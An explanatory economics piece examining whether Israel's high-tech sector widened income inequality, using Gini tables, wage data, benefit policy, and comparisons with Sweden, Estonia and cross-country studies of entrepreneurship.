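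Israeli statistics cover "high-tech", which includes firms of any age that develop software, do research, or make computers, medicines or aircraft. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026), high-tech produced 18.3% of GDP in 2025, up from 6.2% in 1995, and 58% of exports. It employed 11.4% of workers aged 25 to 64, up from 7.9% in 2012.

High-tech workers in Israel earned an average of 31,332 shekels a month in November 2025, according to Central Bureau of Statistics figures reported in Globes' *Average salary reaches NIS 14,677* (2026). The average for all Israeli workers that month was 13,587 shekels, according to Globes' *Average wage in Israel up 4.6% in November* (2026). High-tech had 9.8% of salaried jobs, so the average for all other salaried jobs was about 11,700 shekels, and high-tech paid about 2.7 times that.

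Brand, DeMalach and Peterfreund (2025), in *The Composition of Human Capital and the Wage Premium*, found the same ratio between median wages in an international skills survey of 2022–23. It had been 2.3 in 2014–15 and averages 1.8 in comparable countries. The gap may have widened further since. According to Globes' *Average wage rises, tech wages jump*, average high-tech pay in May 2026 was 13.7% higher than a year earlier while the number of jobs hardly changed, though one month's average can include large bonuses.

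### Did inequality rise with high-tech?

Inequality in Israel has grown alongside the high-tech sector, according to Flug, Margalit and colleagues (2024) in *High-Tech as a Driver for Intergenerational Mobility in Israel*. The table compares the two. The Gini coefficients up to 2015 come from Dahan's *Income Inequality in Israel* (2017), which used the statistics bureau's surveys. The later ones come from *Report on the Dimensions of Poverty and Income Inequality* (Kasir, Pines and Flam, 2024), which used administrative records, so the 2015 and 2019 rows are not directly comparable.

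| Year | High-tech share of GDP | Gini before taxes and benefits | Gini after taxes and benefits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 6.2% | 0.497 | 0.337 | 0.160 |
| 2001 | 12.5% | 0.528 | 0.357 | 0.171 |
| 2003 | 11.3% | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.158 |
| 2007 | 13.3% | 0.513 | 0.383 | 0.130 |
| 2011 | 12.4% | 0.497 | 0.379 | 0.118 |
| 2015 | 14.3% | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.106 |
| 2019 | 15.6% | 0.494 | 0.375 | 0.119 |
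| 2023 | 18.7% | 0.494 | 0.369 | 0.125 |

The late 1990s fit the claim best, because high-tech's share of GDP doubled between 1995 and 2001 while inequality before taxes and benefits rose. Measured inequality after taxes and benefits rose by 0.020 over those years, but the bureau's 1997 survey change accounts for all of that increase.

The claim fits the data poorly after 2001. The Gini coefficient before taxes and benefits peaked at 0.537 in 2002 and then fell for more than a decade. The Gini after taxes and benefits kept rising until 2006, when it reached 0.392, although high-tech's share of GDP was only slightly larger in 2005 (12.9%) than in 2001 (12.5%). The Gini after taxes and benefits was 0.369 in both 2003 and 2023, even though high-tech's share of GDP rose by two-thirds between those years.

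### Jobs, immigration and benefit cuts

Dahan attributes much of the rise and fall in inequality before taxes and benefits to unemployment. In his regressions on annual data from 1979 to 2015, each additional percentage point of unemployment is associated with a Gini coefficient 0.006 to 0.011 higher. Unemployment fell from 11% in 2003 to about 5% in 2015, which would imply a fall of 0.036 to 0.064 in the Gini, and the actual fall was 0.055. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dahan had at most 35 observations, could adjust for only one other factor at a time, and estimated the relationship from the same years it is meant to explain.

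Data on households with no market income (income from work or capital) support his account. Between 2002 and 2011, the share of such households fell from 30% to 15% among ultra-Orthodox Jews, from 23% to 17% among Arab citizens and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. The OECD's *Middle‑class workers in Israel* estimates that about 250,000 people in low-income households joined the workforce between the early 2000s and about 2020, many of them women taking part-time jobs as second earners. When a household goes from no pay to low pay, the Gini before taxes and benefits falls, regardless of how much programmers earn.

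Immigration also raised inequality and later lowered it. About 600,000 Jewish immigrants, mostly from the former Soviet Union, arrived in the first half of the 1990s, a number equal to 13% of Israel's 1989 population. Many were well educated but spoke little Hebrew, so they took low-paid jobs. Inequality fell as they moved into work that matched their training.

High-tech might have caused some of the job growth, because its staff spend money in shops and restaurants. Brand and Regev (2015), in *The Dual Labor Market*, found that fewer workers were moving between high-tech and the rest of the economy, and that the productivity gap between the two had widened. These findings suggest that the sector's success did not make other industries more efficient, but they are weaker evidence on whether spending by its staff created jobs.

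Policy explains why households' market incomes became more equal but their final incomes did not. In 2003 the Israeli government cut income support and child allowances and began lowering income tax. Benefits and other transfers fell from 19.7% of net household income in 2002 to 13.1% in 2015, and direct taxes fell from 30.6% to 21.2%. The remaining social security payments also became less targeted at poorer households, which tended to receive more in 2002. By 2015 there was no correlation between a household's income rank and what it received.

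If taxes and benefits had reduced the Gini by as much in 2015 as in 2002, it would have been 0.303 instead of 0.366. This gap overstates the harm, because the benefit cuts pushed some people into work, which helped lower inequality before taxes and benefits. Researchers at the Taub Center, an Israeli policy institute, found the same delay among working-age people and also linked it to the cuts and tax reductions after 2003. The government has not reversed the cuts to income support. The number of people eligible for it fell from 60,316 in 2023 to 57,093 in 2024, according to the Taub Center's *Welfare Chapter State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025).

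### How high-tech still widens the gaps

High-tech can raise inequality even while other changes reduce it by more. If everyone in high-tech earned one wage and everyone else earned another, lower wage, the Gini coefficient of pay would equal the sector's share of all pay minus its share of employees. With 8% of employees in high-tech earning 2.3 times as much as others, roughly as in the early 2010s, the Gini would be 0.087. With 11.4% earning 2.7 times as much, it would be 0.144. The real effect is smaller, because pay varies within both groups and many people outside high-tech earn more than some people in it. Still, inequality would probably have fallen further if high-tech jobs had been spread more widely or had paid less.

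Access to those jobs is very uneven. Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2025), in *Employment in the High-Tech Sector and Technology Occupations*, found that Jewish men who are not ultra-Orthodox make up about 35% of people aged 25 to 65 but 61% of the high-tech labour force. This group includes a small number of "others", who are neither Jewish nor Arab. Arab men make up 3% of the high-tech labour force and Arab women 1%, although Arab citizens are about a fifth of the population. Ultra-Orthodox women are better represented, with a share of the high-tech labour force that is about two-thirds of their share of the population, and they work mostly in software and similar services.

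The sector's pay gap has grown mainly at large firms. Brand and colleagues used the pay changes of workers who switched employers between 2010 and 2022 to estimate how much each firm pays for the same person's work. The best-paying fifth of high-tech firms employed 18% of the sector's staff in 2010 and 39% in 2022, and accounted for about 90% of its job growth. In 2022 these firms averaged 171 employees, and 39% of their staff worked for multinationals. Brand and colleagues found no sign that the quality of high-tech workers had improved relative to others. So the wider gap came partly from employment moving to a few highly productive companies, much as in the American research on superstar firms, while the founding of new firms contributed only indirectly.

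The Gini coefficients miss much of the money that start-ups make for their owners. When share options are taxed as capital gains, employees' gains on them are mostly absent from the wage records that Brand and colleagues used. In household surveys, capital income makes up only 5.7% of the income of the top tenth of households. Tax data, which cover individuals, show much more capital income at the top. The top tenth receive 82% of all capital income and the top 1% receive 58%, according to the Adva Center's *Social Report 2026*. Adva Center, which campaigns for equality, concludes that official indices understate inequality, and the tax data support that conclusion.

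Workers' share of national income also fell, from 63.3% in 2000 to 56% in 2024, so surveys that leave out capital income miss a growing part of the total. Sales and listings of Israeli technology companies were worth a record $84 billion in 2025, about 15% of GDP. Much of that belonged to foreign investors, and a listing's value is not cash. But whatever Israelis gained would not appear in either the Gini coefficient or the labour share.

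The Israeli evidence suggests that high-tech widened pay gaps and probably enriched a small group of owners, though nobody has measured the owners' gains well. High-tech does not explain the main turning points in measured inequality, which followed employment and benefits more closely. High-tech workers also pay more than a third of the income tax on wages, so the sector supplies much of the money that the government could use to reduce the gaps.

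### Sweden: equal incomes and unequal wealth

Sweden is home to Spotify, the payments company Klarna and the makers of *Minecraft* and *Candy Crush*, but its high-tech sector is a much smaller part of the economy than Israel's. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance* puts Israel's share at more than 2.5 times that of five European countries, including Sweden. Dahan's comparison uses OECD figures for 2013 or the nearest available year.

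| After taxes and benefits | Israel | Estonia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.360 | 0.339 | 0.274 |
| Income share of the poorest fifth | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Income share of the richest tenth | 25.6% | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| People in poverty | 18.6% | 12.3% | 9.0% |

Israel and Sweden differ most at the bottom of the income distribution. The poorest fifth of Israelis get a 37% smaller share of income than the poorest fifth of Swedes, while the richest tenth get a 17% larger share. High-technology salaries would mainly raise the top share, so they cannot explain most of this difference.

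Wage bargaining is one reason for Sweden's narrow income gaps. Sweden has no legal minimum wage, but collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten employees. Since 1997 the agreement in the export industries has set a norm for pay rises in other industries, so a cleaner's pay rises at roughly the same rate as a factory worker's. In Israel, collective agreements covered about half of workers in 2012, down from 79% in 1981.

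Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein (1997), in *Pay Inequality*, explain how this kind of bargaining can help productive firms. Suppose a hotel worker produces 400,000 kronor a year and a software engineer produces 1 million. If each firm bargained alone, it might pay them 300,000 and 700,000. A national agreement might set their pay at 340,000 and 600,000. The hotel's profit per worker then falls from 100,000 kronor to 60,000, and some hotels close, while the software firm's rises from 300,000 to 400,000. Narrow pay gaps may therefore help Swedish start-ups grow while making their owners richer.

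Sweden also taxes capital lightly compared with wages. It abolished its inheritance tax at the end of 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007. The standard tax on capital income is 30%, while the top rate on wages is over 50%. A founder can hold her shares through her own company. If that company sells her stake in an unlisted start-up, it usually pays no tax on the gain, and she pays tax only when she takes the money out. Until then, her personal income does not include the gain, so part of the equality in Sweden's income statistics comes from rich people keeping money in their companies.

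Jesper Roine and Daniel Waldenström (2008) found in *The Evolution of Top Incomes in an Egalitarian Society* that the rise in Swedish top income shares since about 1980 resembled those in Britain and the United States when capital gains were included, but was much smaller without them. This agrees with the Swedish records of individual business owners, in which income from owning a company had only a marginal effect at the top.

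UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2024* puts Sweden's Gini coefficient for wealth at about 0.75, the same as that of the United States. Wealth is more concentrated than income in every region (*World Inequality Report 2026*), but the gap is unusually wide in Sweden. Part of the reason is that Swedes pay no university tuition fees and very little for health care, and can expect a state pension, so people on ordinary incomes have less need to save. In *Public Pensions*, David Domeij and Paul Klein (2002) used a model to show that the pension system can account for much of Sweden's concentration of wealth.

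Wealth statistics do not count state pensions. If a Swede has 200,000 kronor in the bank and a state pension worth 3 million over her retirement, they count only the 200,000. Someone in a country without state pensions who saved 3 million would look fifteen times as wealthy, though her old age might be no more comfortable. Sweden's wealth figure therefore exaggerates how insecure most Swedes are, but not how much its richest families own. The exact level is also uncertain, because Sweden stopped keeping a full register of personal wealth when it abolished the wealth tax.

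### Estonia: a start-up boom and narrower income gaps

Estonia has about 1.3 million people. Its start-up sector grew out of Skype, an internet phone service that a Swede and a Dane founded in 2003 with a team of Estonian engineers. The American company eBay bought it two years later for $2.6 billion. Former Skype employees founded or funded many other firms, and the money-transfer company Wise and the taxi app Bolt have since become worth billions. Estonian start-ups raised about €1.3 billion in 2022, nearly half of it for Bolt. That year Estonia had the highest share of workers in high-tech services in the European Union, according to Debowy and colleagues, although Israel's share was more than one and a half times as high.

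Income inequality in Estonia fell during most of the boom. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, puts the country's Gini coefficient after taxes and benefits at 0.356 in 2014, 0.306 in 2021 and 0.318 in 2023. Other changes probably did more than start-ups to reduce inequality. The minimum wage rose by 65% between 2014 and 2021, while the average wage rose by 54%. In 2018 the government also raised the tax-free allowance for low earners and withdrew it from high earners.

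The effect of start-ups on Estonian owners is harder to measure. Since 2000, Estonian companies have paid tax on profits only when they distribute them, so founders have a good reason to leave money in their firms, where income surveys do not count it. Foreign investors own much of the largest companies, and Estonia's figures do not include their gains.

In Kasir and colleagues' comparison, Estonia also had one of the highest poverty rates in the OECD in 2021. The OECD defines poverty as having less than half the median income. Rapid wage growth raises the poverty line, so measured poverty can increase if pensions rise more slowly than wages, even if no pensioner becomes poorer.

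### What three countries can show

Estonia after 2014 and Israel after 2006 show that a start-up sector can grow without a rise in the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits. However, inequality might have fallen even faster without the start-ups, and these two examples cannot rule that out.

These comparisons are also a poor basis for explaining why countries differ. Israel ranks highest, Estonia second and Sweden lowest on both inequality after taxes and benefits and the share of workers in high-tech services. Social spending follows the reverse order, with Israel lowest and Sweden highest. With only three countries, the rankings fit both the explanation that start-ups cause inequality and the explanation that low social spending does. The countries also differ in many other ways, such as Israel's wars and Estonia's Soviet past. Comparing one country with itself over time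 removes many of these differences, as it does for cities, so the Israeli table is better evidence than the three-country one.

### Studies of many countries

Larger samples let researchers adjust for more differences between countries, but the results depend heavily on what they count as entrepreneurship, and these three studies measure it quite differently.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
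|---|---|---|---|
| Henrekson and Sanandaji (2014), *Small Business Activity Does Not Measure Entrepreneurship* | 50 countries, 1996–2010 | Billionaires who founded their firms | More of them where fewer people are self-employed |
| Benos and Tsiachtsiras (2019), *Innovation and Income Inequality* | 29 countries | Patents, matched to inventors | More innovation goes with lower inequality |
| McLaughlin and Stanley (2016), *Regulation and Income Inequality* | 175 countries | Number of steps needed to register a firm | More steps go with higher inequality |

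Magnus Henrekson and Tino Sanandaji found 996 self-made billionaires on the Forbes lists. Countries with more of them per person tended to be richer and to have lower taxes and more venture capital, but fewer small businesses and a lower rate of new firms. The study does not measure inequality, but it shows that countries with many business owners often have few very successful start-ups. A study that counts all owners may therefore not measure start-up activity at all.

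Patrick McLaughlin and Laura Stanley found that a country with one standard deviation more steps to register a business has a Gini coefficient about 1.5% higher, for example 0.406 instead of 0.400, and the richest tenth's share of income is 5.6% higher. This agrees with Jones and Kim's argument that easier entry shortens founders' time at the top. But countries with weak governments often have both slow registration and wide income gaps, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of slow registration from that of weak government.

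The negative link that Nikos Benos and Georgios Tsiachtsiras found between innovation and inequality appears to conflict with the positive link between patents and top incomes in US states. Both can be true if innovation raises the top 1%'s share of income but also raises pay among the rest, since the Gini coefficient depends on everyone's income. Aghion and colleagues found no significant link between patents and the Gini coefficient in the United States.

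Unequal countries have more entrepreneurs mainly because people often turn to self-employment out of necessity where jobs are scarce, so inequality and entrepreneurship can both be high without either causing the other. Owners of established small businesses, such as pharmacists and builders, mostly have middle or high incomes, and having more of them could reduce or increase inequality, depending on what they would otherwise earn. Founders of high-growth firms are too few to change the self-employment rate, but they can greatly increase the share of income going to top earners.

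Israel's self-employment rate alone can be a misleading measure of entrepreneurship. Only 3% of high-tech workers there are self-employed, compared with 13% in the rest of the economy, according to Debowy and colleagues. If thousands of Israeli shopkeepers took jobs at start-ups, a study that used self-employment to measure entrepreneurship would show a decline.

Comparisons over time within many countries avoid some of these problems, but Gini coefficients move slowly, so changes in statistics offices' methods can distort the results. Israel's new surveys in 1997 raised its measured Gini after taxes and benefits by 6% in a single year, four times the difference that McLaughlin and Stanley associate with one standard deviation in the number of steps needed to register a business.
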